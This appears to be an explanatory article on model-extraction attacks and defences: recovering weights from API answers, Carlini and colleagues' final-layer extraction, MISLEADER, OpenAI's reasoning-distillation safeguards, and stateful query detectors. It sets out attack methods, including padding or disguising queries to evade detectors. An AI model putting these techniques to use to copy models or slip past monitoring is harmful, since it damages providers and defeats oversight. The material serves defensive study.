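# Defending Hosted AI Models Against Copying: Adversarial Training, Query Monitoring and Physical Security

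## What is an extraction query, and what can it take from a hosted model?

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model, or of some of its abilities, from its answers to queries. Someone can do this without breaking in, using only an account, a supply of inputs and a way of turning the answers into a second model, and may look like any other customer. A company can also lose a model when someone steals the file that holds it. Defences against extraction and file theft have little in common because they protect different parts of the system.

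### A hosted model and the two routes to a copy

Customers reach a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that the provider accepts over the internet. A customer's program or a chat page sends an input to the API, which checks the account, records the charge and passes the input to a server. The server uses the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to compute an answer and sends it back. The weights stay in the provider's storage and in the memory of its servers. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), customers usually pay per query and see inputs and outputs, but not the model's design or parameters.

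Copying is a threat only where the provider doesn't let users download the model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared five machine-learning services. BigML and PredictionIO let users download a trained model, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft only let them query it.

Someone who wants a copy anyway can go through the answers or through the machines. Going through the answers means sending many queries and then training, or calculating, a copy from what comes back. Going through the machines means reaching the weights themselves and moving them out of the provider's systems, which security engineers call exfiltration. A thief with the weights has the original and needs only the hardware to run it. A copy made from answers is nearly always an approximation. (RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of weights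 on a five-step scale, SL1 to SL5.)

A few attacks don't fit neatly into either category. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) lists attackers who infer a model's design or weights by measuring the machine's power draw, electromagnetic emissions, timing or cache use while the model runs. These attackers typically need physical access to the hardware, or a program of their own on the same host, so their attacks are best grouped with attacks on the machine.

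An extraction query is a query that someone sends to collect an answer for training or reconstructing a copy of a model. Its wording need not be unusual, since a person who wants one proof explained and a company collecting thousands of proofs can send exactly the same sentence. The difference is what they do with the answer. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Engineers routinely use it to turn their own large model into one that is cheaper to run, but using it on someone else's model without permission is extraction.

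### Three queries that recover a small model

The clearest case is logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability p between 0 and 1. Suppose a provider hosts one with two inputs and returns p to the customer. Three numbers are secret: w1, w2 and b. The squeezing step is public knowledge and anyone can undo it:

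log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

where log is the natural logarithm and w·x stands for w1x1 + w2x2. So each answer gives the attacker one linear equation in the three unknowns, and three well-chosen queries settle them.

| Query (x1, x2) | Answer p | log(p / (1 − p)) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | about 2 | w1 + b = 2, so w1 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | about −1 | w2 + b = −1, so w2 = −1 |

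The attacker now has a copy of the model. At (1, 1), a point the attacker never queried, the copy computes 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 and returns a probability of 0.73, as the original would. The table says "about" because the API rounds its answers to two decimal places, which gives weights of 1.99 and −0.99 instead of 2 and −1. With more decimal places, the attacker could recover the weights more exactly.

The attack takes d + 1 queries for a model with d inputs, provided no query repeats information from the others. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on a collection of two-class data sets and needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, after which the copy and the original gave the same label on every input they tested. This cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. The cost did not depend on the size of the training set, so a provider could spend heavily on data and have the model copied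 for the price of a few dozen predictions. The researchers also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's service, and copied a handwritten-digit recogniser with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

The obvious countermeasure is to return only the label, which gives the attacker less information per query. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. But Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that matched their targets on more than 99% of the input space for several types of model, using up to a hundred times as many queries.

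### Why attackers imitate large networks instead of solving them

A neural network stacks many units like the one above, with a non-linear step after each layer, so an attacker can no longer recover its numbers by solving linear equations. Tramèr and colleagues faced this problem with a network that had one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown numbers. No formula gives the solution, so they started from a guess and adjusted it until its probabilities fitted the answers they had collected. With 1,112 queries, the result matched the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and with 11,125 queries, on 99.96%. This method is closer to training than to algebra, and it can produce a network that fits the collected answers but differs from the original.

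An attacker cannot recover the exact weights of the original model from its answers alone. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the total input to a unit and halving its output leaves the network's answers unchanged, as does reordering the units in a layer. Countless sets of weights therefore produce identical answers, and an attacker can hope at most for a functionally equivalent copy.

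Even this can take too many queries to be practical. The same researchers proved that certain two-layer networks, 3k units wide, take on the order of p^k queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input can take. For images with 256 brightness levels and a network only 30 units wide, that is about 2⁸⁰ queries. These networks return zero everywhere except in one tiny region, which the attacker has to find by searching. This is a worst case, and networks that people actually train are much easier to extract.

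Cryptographers have made progress in extracting the weights of small networks. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight units, where earlier attacks had stalled at about the third layer. Their method works through the network one layer at a time, looking for inputs at which a single unit switches on or off. The slope of the output changes abruptly at those inputs, which reveals the unit's weights. The method assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input and sees raw outputs, and that the network uses 64-bit arithmetic. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, have since removed the need to know the architecture. Raw outputs are harder to do without. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label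 Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, studied the case where the API returns only labels. They found that some units almost never switch, and that finding an input that switches one gets exponentially harder with depth.

Large language models break nearly every assumption on that list. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, give five reasons why the exact methods do not carry over:

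- The models take tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, so an attacker cannot nudge an input by a tiny amount and watch the output move.
- They use other activation functions than ReLU.
- They contain components, such as attention, that the methods cannot handle.
- They are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted so far.
- Their APIs return numbers of limited precision.

Researchers are starting to overcome some of these obstacles in the laboratory. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked small image models that use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. The models were transformers, the design behind today's language models. With 8,193 queries, they recovered most of the weight directions in the first layer of a feed-forward block, one of the repeated parts of a transformer. Rounding the outputs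 hindered the attack only until they changed the spacing of their queries. However, they fed numbers directly into the block and read its raw output, which an ordinary API doesn't allow.

To copy a large model's abilities, an attacker writes or generates prompts, records the hosted model's answers, and trains a student model on the pairs. AI companies have reported campaigns of this kind against their own models. Much of the research, however, concerns image classifiers. Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, of which 47 were about these classifiers, and judged the work on other models too scattered to support general conclusions about method.

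### Accuracy and agreement

Two measures of a copy's quality are in common use, and a copy can score well on one but poorly on the other. Both can be defined on a set of N test inputs with known correct answers y.

Accuracy = share of inputs on which copy(x) = y

Agreement = share of inputs on which copy(x) = original(x)

Many papers call a copy's agreement with the original model "fidelity". Suppose the original gets 90 of 100 test questions right. A copy that reproduces all its answers, including the errors, has 100% agreement and 90% accuracy, while a copy that gets every question right has 100% accuracy but only 90% agreement. A competitor who wants a cheap product cares about accuracy. Someone who wants to rehearse an attack on the original in private needs agreement, because an attack that works on the copy should then work on the original.

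It is difficult to train a copy that agrees closely with the original model. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had the original's full training data and settings, yet the copy reached at most 93.4% agreement. High agreement also doesn't show that an attacker has recovered the weights. When Biswas and colleagues compared the two directly on very small networks, agreement was at least 98.9% and stayed high even in runs where they recovered the signs of the weights less accurately. On two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, agreement reached only 56% and 58%, even though the researchers read internal values that no customer could see.

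Neither formula works unchanged for a chatbot, because two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word. The usual substitute is a set of benchmark tasks with checkable answers, which measures accuracy on those tasks but largely does not measure agreement.

### What Carlini and colleagues recovered in 2024

In one case, exact recovery worked on production language models, but only for the final layer. This layer is a matrix that turns an internal list of h numbers into one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is far larger than h, the scores can vary in only h independent ways. Carlini and colleagues collected the scores for more than h prompts and counted the independent directions to find h, the model's internal width. A further calculation gave the matrix itself, up to an unknown h × h transformation. For under $20, they recovered the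 whole final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, whose widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish.

OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token through a setting called logit bias. The researchers could recover the remaining scores by raising four tokens at a time into the top five. Their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), reports that Google, and then OpenAI on 3 March 2024, restricted the combined use of the two features. This made the attack more expensive but still possible. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user noticed that, under the restriction, the bias still affected which token the model produced but no longer changed the reported probabilities.

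The attack recovers only one layer, because its linear algebra does not work past the non-linear step behind that layer. In a later attack, Chen and Gong (2026, *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*) extracted the output layer of a small model from chosen tokens alone, without probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many providers, still returned probabilities.

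### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, at the point (0.10, 0.10), the small model from the table computes 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, which gives a probability of 0.52 and the answer "yes". Moving each input by 0.05, to (0.05, 0.15), lowers the sum to −0.05 and the probability to 0.49, so the answer changes to "no". Anyone who knows the weights can see that lowering an input with a positive weight, or raising one with a negative weight, lowers the sum. One reason people extract models is to craft adversarial examples on the copy and try them on the original. The more alike the two models are, the more often the examples carry over.

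Adversarial training is the standard remedy. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, describe it as generating adversarial examples with the attacker's own methods and retraining the model on a data set that includes them. In symbols, the trainer looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here f_θ is the model, x an input, y its correct answer, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The inner maximum represents an attacker who looks for the change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that raises the loss most. The outer part represents a defender who adjusts the weights θ to make the average loss E over the training data as small as possible under those worst changes. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of inputs, searches for a damaging δ for each, updates the weights on the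 altered batch, and repeats.

In the formula, f can be either the served model or a detector, a separate program that examines queries or accounts and flags likely extraction. If f is the served model, x is a customer's input, and training changes the probabilities that an extractor collects. If f is the detector, x is a record of traffic, δ is whatever an attacker might do to disguise it (such as rewording prompts or mixing in innocent ones), and the served model's answers don't change. The choice matters because adversarial training of the served model may make copying easier, while adversarial training of the detector is meant to make it harder.

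### True and false positive rates

A detector can miss extraction or mistakenly flag ordinary use. The true positive rate is the share of extraction cases it flags; the rest go undetected. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary cases it flags. A case may be a single query, an account or a whole batch of traffic, and a rate measured for one does not apply to the others.

Suppose a provider tests its detector on 200 accounts known to be extracting and 10,000 known to be honest. The detector flags 180 of the extractors and 100 of the honest customers. Its true positive rate is 180/200, or 90%, and its false positive rate is 100/10,000, or 1%. Most detectors give each account a suspicion score, and the provider picks the threshold above which an account is flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more extractors but also more honest customers. A detector that flags everybody has a true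 positive rate of 100%, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

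## Does adversarial training make a model harder to copy?

A provider can train the served model adversarially for either of two purposes, and the evidence on them points in opposite directions. Training a model to stay right on slightly altered inputs seems to make it a little easier to copy. Training it so that copies turn out badly makes copying harder, though far less so when the attacker can switch methods. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. For large language models, OpenAI has published figures on a narrower problem, the theft of a model's hidden reasoning. (Adversarial training of a detector is a separate matter.)

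### Copying classifiers that resist altered images

Khaled and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained models on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). The model under attack was a ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers, for SVHN and CIFAR-10, and a much smaller network for MNIST. They trained one version of each model in the ordinary way and several more on a training set enlarged with adversarial examples. Then they ran the same extraction attack on every version.

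They made the adversarial examples in two ways. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the model's loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

Here ∇ₓL is the slope of the loss with respect to each input value, and the method uses only its sign. In the previous section, the shift from (0.10, 0.10) to (0.05, 0.15) that changed the small model's answer was one FGSM step with ε = 0.05. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several such steps, recomputing the slope each time and pulling back any pixel that has moved beyond the limit. In a deep network the slope changes from point to point, so several steps usually produce a more damaging change than one.

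The extraction attack, KnockoffNets, can copy a model using images unrelated to the model's subject. To copy the house-number model, the researchers sent it ImageNet pictures of everyday objects and scenes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The model returns ten digit probabilities even for a photograph of a dog, and thousands of such answers reveal how it responds to shapes and edges. The researchers then trained a network of a different design, VGG-16, to reproduce the probabilities. The accuracies for SVHN, in percent, were as follows.

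| Training of the served model | ε | Served model | Copy, 15,000 queries | Copy, 25,000 queries | Copy, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 96.1 | 57.2 | 71.7 | 84.3 |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 96.3 | 59.4 | 72.1 | 85.7 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 96.5 | 61.1 | 76.3 | 86.5 |
| FGSM | 0.10 | 96.4 | 62.9 | 78.1 | 86.4 |
| FGSM | 0.15 | 96.4 | 61.5 | 75.5 | 84.1 |
| PGD | 0.03 | 96.5 | 59.4 | 72.1 | 84.6 |
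| PGD | 0.05 | 96.4 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 86.8 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 96.5 | 65.4 | 76.3 | 85.7 |
| PGD | 0.15 | 96.4 | 62.8 | 74.8 | 84.8 |

With 15,000 queries, the copy of the ordinary model reached 57.2% accuracy, and the copy of the PGD model with ε = 0.10 reached 65.4%. The second copy also agreed with its original more often, 65.8% of the time compared with 57.5%. If accuracy rises linearly between the query budgets in the table, an attacker would need about 20,700 queries to copy the ordinary model to the same accuracy. Copying the adversarially trained model would then take a little over a quarter fewer queries, which fits the researchers' own estimate. Across the three data sets, they found that copies of adversarially trained models were up to 1.2 times as accurate as copies of ordinary models.

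The advantage shrinks as the attacker makes more queries. Averaged over the eight adversarially trained models, it was 4.8 points at 15,000 queries, 3.4 at 25,000 and 1.3 at 50,000. At 50,000 queries, the copy of the PGD model with ε = 0.10 was only 1.4 points ahead of the copy of the ordinary model, and the copy of the FGSM model with ε = 0.15 was slightly behind it.

Some of these gains may be luck. The published table has no error bars, and all eight comparisons rest on a single copy of the ordinary model at each budget. If that one training run went badly, all eight gains would look too large. A later paper, *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), reports standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.8 points across five runs of each extraction attack, for copies of undefended models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Its attacks were different, so the comparison is loose,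 but with a spread like that, chance could easily produce a gap of 1.4 points and would rarely produce one of 8. The SVHN results may also contain a copying error, because the FGSM and PGD rows for ε = 0.03 match to the second decimal in both accuracy and agreement at 15,000 and 25,000 queries.

### Why a robust model might be easier to copy

Khaled and colleagues point out that adversarial training changes a model's decision boundary (the line between inputs that get different answers) and its probabilities, which are what the attacker learns from. They don't explain how these changes help the attacker. One possibility is that a model trained to resist small changes varies more gently from one input to the next, so each answer gives the attacker more information about nearby answers. An attacker with few queries would benefit most from that, and the gains are largest at the smallest query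 budget. But many other advantages would also shrink as the copy improved, so this pattern is weak evidence. The copies' accuracy also doesn't rise steadily with ε. It peaks at 0.05 or 0.10 and is lower at 0.15.

Khaled and colleagues gave their attacker probabilities throughout. Repeating the attack with labels instead would help to identify the cause of the gap. If the gap disappeared, the probabilities would be the cause.

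Accuracy could in principle explain the result instead, because the adversarially trained SVHN models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers, with accuracies of 91.8%, 93.6% and 97.1%, in 180 different ways each. They found that copies of the more accurate models agreed with the originals more often. Copies reproduce a model's correct answers much better than its mistakes, so a model with fewer mistakes is easier to match.

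Higher accuracy can't be the main cause of the increase in agreement. The PGD model with ε = 0.10 classified 0.33 percentage points more of the test images correctly than the ordinary model. Even if the copy matched it on all of those extra images and would otherwise have missed them all, agreement would have risen by only 0.33 points, but it rose by 8.33. The two most accurate models, FGSM with ε = 0.05 and PGD with ε = 0.03, also gave copies that were below average for the adversarially trained group at 15,000 queries.

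The extra training data may also explain why the adversarially trained models were easier to copy. They saw the original images plus altered versions, while the ordinary model saw only the originals. Perhaps training on many altered images, even randomly altered ones, would make a model easier to copy. The study did not include a control model trained on images with random noise, which would have shown whether the adversarial alterations matter.

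The researchers generated the adversarial examples only once, before retraining, which also limits how far the result generalizes. *Trading Inference Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) credits the standard method with the best robustness so far. That method follows the formula in the previous section and generates new examples throughout training. This usually changes a model more, so the effect on copying could be larger or quite different. The experiment tested one attack on small images, so it can't settle that question and provides very little evidence about chatbots.

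On this evidence, a provider with good reason to fear adversarial examples should keep adversarial training. Someone who fools a road-sign classifier with a few stickers can cause an accident, while the copier's advantage at 50,000 queries is a point or two. To make copying harder, it would make more sense to restrict the number of queries or the detail of the answers.

### Robustness carries over to the copy

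Khaled and colleagues also tested the copies on adversarial examples. Copies of adversarially trained models resisted them better than copies of ordinary models did, and about as well as the originals. The thief therefore gets some of the protection from the provider's adversarial training without generating any adversarial examples.

However, the test was fairly lenient. The researchers say the adversarial examples were designed to fool the original model, and suggest that such examples have less effect on a copy that learned from very different images. A stricter test would build new examples against each copy, because a copy may resist examples made for another model but still fail on ones made for it.

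*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) later supported the general finding under harder conditions. Its attack copies both the accuracy and the robustness of a model, using only the labels the model returns and no natural images. Hiding the probabilities therefore doesn't stop an attacker from copying robustness. Whether robust models are easier to copy is a separate question, because an attacker can steal robustness even if it doesn't make the theft easier.

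### Training against the copier

A provider can also aim the training at extraction itself. MISLEADER, the defence that Cheng and colleagues propose, keeps the min-max form of adversarial training but changes the opponent. In the earlier formula, the opponent altered an input. Here, it trains a copy:

min_d max_s [ E_(x∼P) L( f(x), d(x) ) − λ · E_(x∼P′) L( s(x), d(x) ) ]

In this formula, f is the provider's original model, d is the replacement that the provider will serve, and s is a simulated copy. P is the set of the provider's training images, and P′ is a set of altered versions that stand in for the attacker's unknown queries. The first loss measures how far the replacement departs from the original on ordinary images, and the second measures the copy's error in imitating the replacement. Because the second loss is subtracted, the copy that imitates the replacement best gives the inner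 maximum. The outer minimization then searches for a replacement that stays close to the original but that even the best copy imitates poorly.

The number λ sets how much service quality the provider will trade for protection. Suppose replacement A has a first loss of 0.10 and its best imitator has an error of 0.5, while replacement B has a first loss of 0.12 and its best imitator has an error of 1.0. The provider picks the replacement with the lower score. With λ = 0.1, A scores 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 and B scores 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, so the provider picks B and accepts slightly worse service. With λ = 0.01, A scores 0.095 and B scores 0.11, so the provider picks A.

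No one can try every possible copy, so the training alternates between the two sides:

1. The program alters the training images by cropping, flipping, stretching, recolouring or turning them grey.
2. The simulated copy takes a few training steps towards the replacement's current answers on a batch of altered images.
3. The replacement takes a step that keeps it close to the original model and the correct labels on unaltered images, while moving its answers on the altered images away from the copy's.
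4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with new batches.

Cheng and colleagues trained three networks of different designs in this way and returned the average of their probabilities. When they attacked each network separately, the copies were most accurate if the attacker used the same design as the defender, and averaging three designs leaves the attacker no single design to match.

They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with three attacks. In two of these, the attacker has no suitable images and uses a second network to generate them. The third is KnockoffNets, the attack that Khaled and colleagues used. The last two columns give the copy's accuracy in percent.

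| Attack | Answers the attacker uses | No defence | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images, 20 million queries | Probabilities | 87.4 | 40.7 |
| Generated images, 8 million queries | Labels only | 84.7 | 71.0 |
| KnockoffNets | Probabilities | 85.4 | 54.9 |

Accuracy for customers rose from 94.9% to 95.5%, which the researchers attribute to combining several networks. On MNIST, the accuracy of a copy made from generated images and probabilities fell from 98.8% to 11.8%, barely better than guessing at random among ten digits.

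But the test of service quality used only clean images. The second loss trains the replacement to give hard-to-imitate answers on cropped, tilted and grey pictures. Honest customers send pictures like that too, so the 95.5% may overstate the quality of the answers they get. The provider also has to run three networks for every query.

### What happens when the attacker changes method

Accuracy falls from 87.4% to 40.7% only if the attacker keeps using the probabilities. The attacker can always discard them and keep only the top label, and this label-only attack still produces a copy with 71.0% accuracy. For an attacker who picks the best of the three attacks, the copy's accuracy would fall from 87.4% to 71.0%, a loss of 16 points instead of 47. On CIFAR-100, the label-only attack is the strongest of the three even without a defence, and MISLEADER lowers its result by 17 points, from 72.6%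 to 55.8%. An earlier defence, DNF, lowered it slightly further, to 53.0%.

Losing 16 or 17 points is a real setback for a copier, who might give up or pay for more data. But that loss was measured with attacks that other researchers designed before MISLEADER existed. An attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it might do better. Cheng and colleagues leave the study of attackers and defenders who adapt to each other for future work.

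*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats distillation as a game between a teacher, whose answers must stay useful to customers, and a student that adapts to the teacher's defence. Adaptive students recovered much more than tests with passive students had suggested, and strong distillation remained hard to stop. This fits the MISLEADER figures, where ignoring the probabilities undoes most of the damage to the copy.

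It is also unclear how much of MISLEADER's effect comes from adversarial training. The experiments include no version with λ set to zero, which would keep the three networks but remove the simulated copier. The ensemble could matter a good deal. EDM, an earlier defence that also relies on an ensemble, lowered the copy's accuracy from 85.4% to 68.5% against KnockoffNets on CIFAR-10, more than half of the fall that MISLEADER achieved. This is only weak evidence, because EDM differs from MISLEADER in other ways.

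Making a model resist adversarial examples could conflict with making it hard to copy. A robust model must give steady answers when an input changes slightly, while MISLEADER trains a model to give answers on altered images that an imitator can't easily predict. One model might still manage both, because adversarial examples involve tiny changes to pixels, whereas MISLEADER uses crops and colour shifts. Cheng and colleagues did not measure robustness to adversarial examples.

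### Hidden reasoning in GPT-6.2 Astra

Many large language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the provider hides it from users. This reasoning can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes it valuable for training a student model. Here adversarial training means training the model on attempts to extract the reasoning, so that it learns to refuse them.

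OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports an internal test of the company's defences in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that the model had generated while answering an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The results combine attacks by six models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report. The attackers saw only what the system returned and adapted their attempts to it, which made the test harder than the fixed attacks on MISLEADER.

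At those rates, 10,000 attempts on an earlier request would have yielded about 5,400 successes before and about 20 now. But an attacker can again choose the easier target, which was the earlier request before the change, at 54.0%, and is now the current one, at 0.9%, or about 90 successes in 10,000 attempts. That attacker's success rate has fallen by a factor of 60, not the 270 calculated from the earlier request alone. The reduction is still much larger than in the image experiments, though on a narrower task.

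These figures can't show how much of the improvement is due to training, because OpenAI changed several things between the two tests. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish report, describes the parts:

- OpenAI trained the model to recognise extraction attempts and refuse to reveal its reasoning, while still explaining what users legitimately ask about.
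- Classifiers check what comes in for extraction attempts. Others check what goes out for leaked reasoning, including data that the model passes to other tools.
- The API now ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the new models' reasoning.

The underlying model changed as well, from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2.

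The API change probably explains a good part of the fall for earlier requests. In attacks that OpenAI had described in September, people moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and then asked the model to write it out in readable form. Tying the reasoning to its own conversation blocks those attacks regardless of what the model has learned. It should help less with the current request, where the attacker doesn't need to move anything. The fall from 22.9% to 0.9% therefore seems to come more from training and the classifiers, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. A classifier that caught nearly every leak would produce the same figure even if the training had done nothing.

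Switching the safeguards on one at a time would show whether adversarial training itself makes a model harder to copy. OKDiario reports that OpenAI is also applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, so the company could compare that model with and without them. Until someone runs such a comparison, the result is good evidence for the defences as a set but only weak evidence for adversarial training in particular.

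### Imitation of visible answers

Even if a developer perfectly protected a model's reasoning, customers could still copy the rest of its output. They see the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools, and can train a student model on all of them. OpenAI used this material as the baseline in its study of how cyber capabilities pass from teacher to student. Students could learn without the exact reasoning, though it gave them an advantage in some conditions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body for AI developers, also treats copying the reasoning as one of several methods.

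Training a model to refuse does little to stop copying through its visible answers. A model can learn to refuse requests to print its hidden reasoning because they are recognisable and few honest customers need them granted. But an extraction query for visible answers can be worded exactly like an honest one, so the model has no pattern to learn from a single query.

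## How does adversarial training make a query detector harder to fool?

A stateful detector keeps a record of each account's queries, because a query that looks innocent by itself may look odd beside the last thousand from the same account. The record only helps if the detector can still recognise related queries after an attacker has tried to make them look unrelated. Adversarial training of the detector, not of the served model, is meant to improve that recognition.

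### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built an early detector of this kind. They wanted to catch people searching for adversarial examples, not people copying models, but the same idea applies to extraction. Someone who sees only labels can find an adversarial example by sending thousands of slightly different versions of one picture and noting where the label changes. The detector looks for that repetition:

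1. An encoder, a small neural network, turns each incoming image into a list of 256 numbers. Pictures that look alike to a person should get similar lists.
2. The detector finds the 50 closest lists among the account's earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider cancels the account, and the attacker has to open another.

The detector can raise an alarm no earlier than the 51st query. One standard attack needed about 14,700 queries to produce an adversarial example and set off 288 alarms, or one for every 51 queries. The detector therefore caught the attack at practically every opportunity, and the attacker would have needed almost 300 accounts.

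The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of their ordinary training images would raise an alarm when sent in random order. Because this rate applies to each query, an honest customer who sends 10,000 images could expect about ten false alarms, and a single alarm can close an account. The researchers acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. Their images were also less likely to cause false alarms than some real traffic. A customer's security camera, for example, sends thousands of nearly identical frames, while the training images were a random mix of animals and vehicles.

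### Why extraction queries come in families

Some extraction methods produce the same kind of repetition. An attacker with only a few suitable pictures has to make more, and the most useful ones lie near the served model's decision boundary. In Jacobian-based augmentation (JBA), the attacker trains a rough copy on the first answers, uses the copy to work out which small change to each picture would affect the output most, and sends the changed pictures to the served model. The attacker then retrains the copy and repeats the process. If every round adds one variant of each picture, 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds, or 64 versions of each original. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduces further attacks that use synthetic queries.

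Other methods do not need families. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) sorts extraction attacks by the source of their queries. An attacker can use altered versions of a few real images, a large collection of natural images (as in KnockoffNets), or images from a generator network.

An attacker who does send families of related pictures can hide them among innocent queries. This works against a detector that checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow a normal pattern, because enough padding restores the pattern. It works less well against a search for close neighbours, because the related pictures stay just as close together. If the detector keeps a record of limited length, padding can push old queries out of it, but this takes extra queries. Alternatively, the attacker can disguise the pictures themselves.

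### Seeing through a disguise

The simplest way to compare two images is pixel by pixel, but this is easy to defeat. Adding 0.05 to every pixel value of a small colour image, on a scale from 0 to 1, barely changes how it looks. But the image has 3,072 values, so the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered copy is 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8. A slight rotation can produce an even larger distance. The served model will usually give the altered copy the same label, so the attacker learns the original's label without sending it. Chen and colleagues call this query blinding.

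Their encoder is meant to ignore such changes. They trained it on pairs of images with a contrastive loss:

L = ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² + max( 0, m² − ‖g(y) − g(z)‖² )

Here g is the encoder, x′ is an altered version of x, and y and z are two different images. The first term grows as the encoder places x and x′ farther apart. The second term is positive when y and z are closer together than the margin m, and it grows as they get closer. The researchers used m² = 10. If x and x′ are 1 apart and y and z are 2 apart, the loss is 1 + (10 − 4) = 7. If y and z are 4 apart, the second term is zero, and separating them further would not lower the loss.

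To make x′, the researchers picked at random from eight changes, including rotation, cropping, noise and brightness shifts. They then attacked the detector with strongly disguised queries and counted the alarms for each adversarial example. For comparison, they ran the same attacks against a detector that measured pixel distance.

| Disguise | Queries | Alarms with the encoder | Alarms with pixel distance |
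|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 24,500 | 481 | 60 |
| Scaling of pixel values | 25,700 | 504 | 88 |
| Contrast | 19,100 | 375 | 85 |
| Disguise made by a neural network | 13,400 | 97 | 12 |

The encoder raised between four and eight times as many alarms as a detector using pixel distance. Against the first three disguises, it again raised one alarm for about every 51 queries, so these disguises did not help the attacker. For the fourth, the researchers trained a network to redraw each picture with very different pixels but the same label. This disguise worked better, letting the attacker send about 138 queries per alarm.

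The encoder was trained on changes in brightness, scaling and contrast, among others, but not on the network's redrawings. The redrawing network was trained only to change pixels, not to fool an encoder. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could build a stand-in for the secret encoder and train a network to disguise queries from it. An encoder that has only seen random changes may do badly against changes chosen to defeat it.

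### How SEAT trains its encoder

SEAT (Similarity Encoder by Adversarial Training), which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, applies this approach to extraction and trains the encoder against chosen changes. Zhao and colleagues describe its premise as a difference in similarity structure between extraction queries and ordinary ones. In the notation above, the adversarial version of the training can be written as

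min_g E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ‖g(x) − g(x + δ)‖² + max( 0, m² − ‖g(y) − g(z)‖² ) ]

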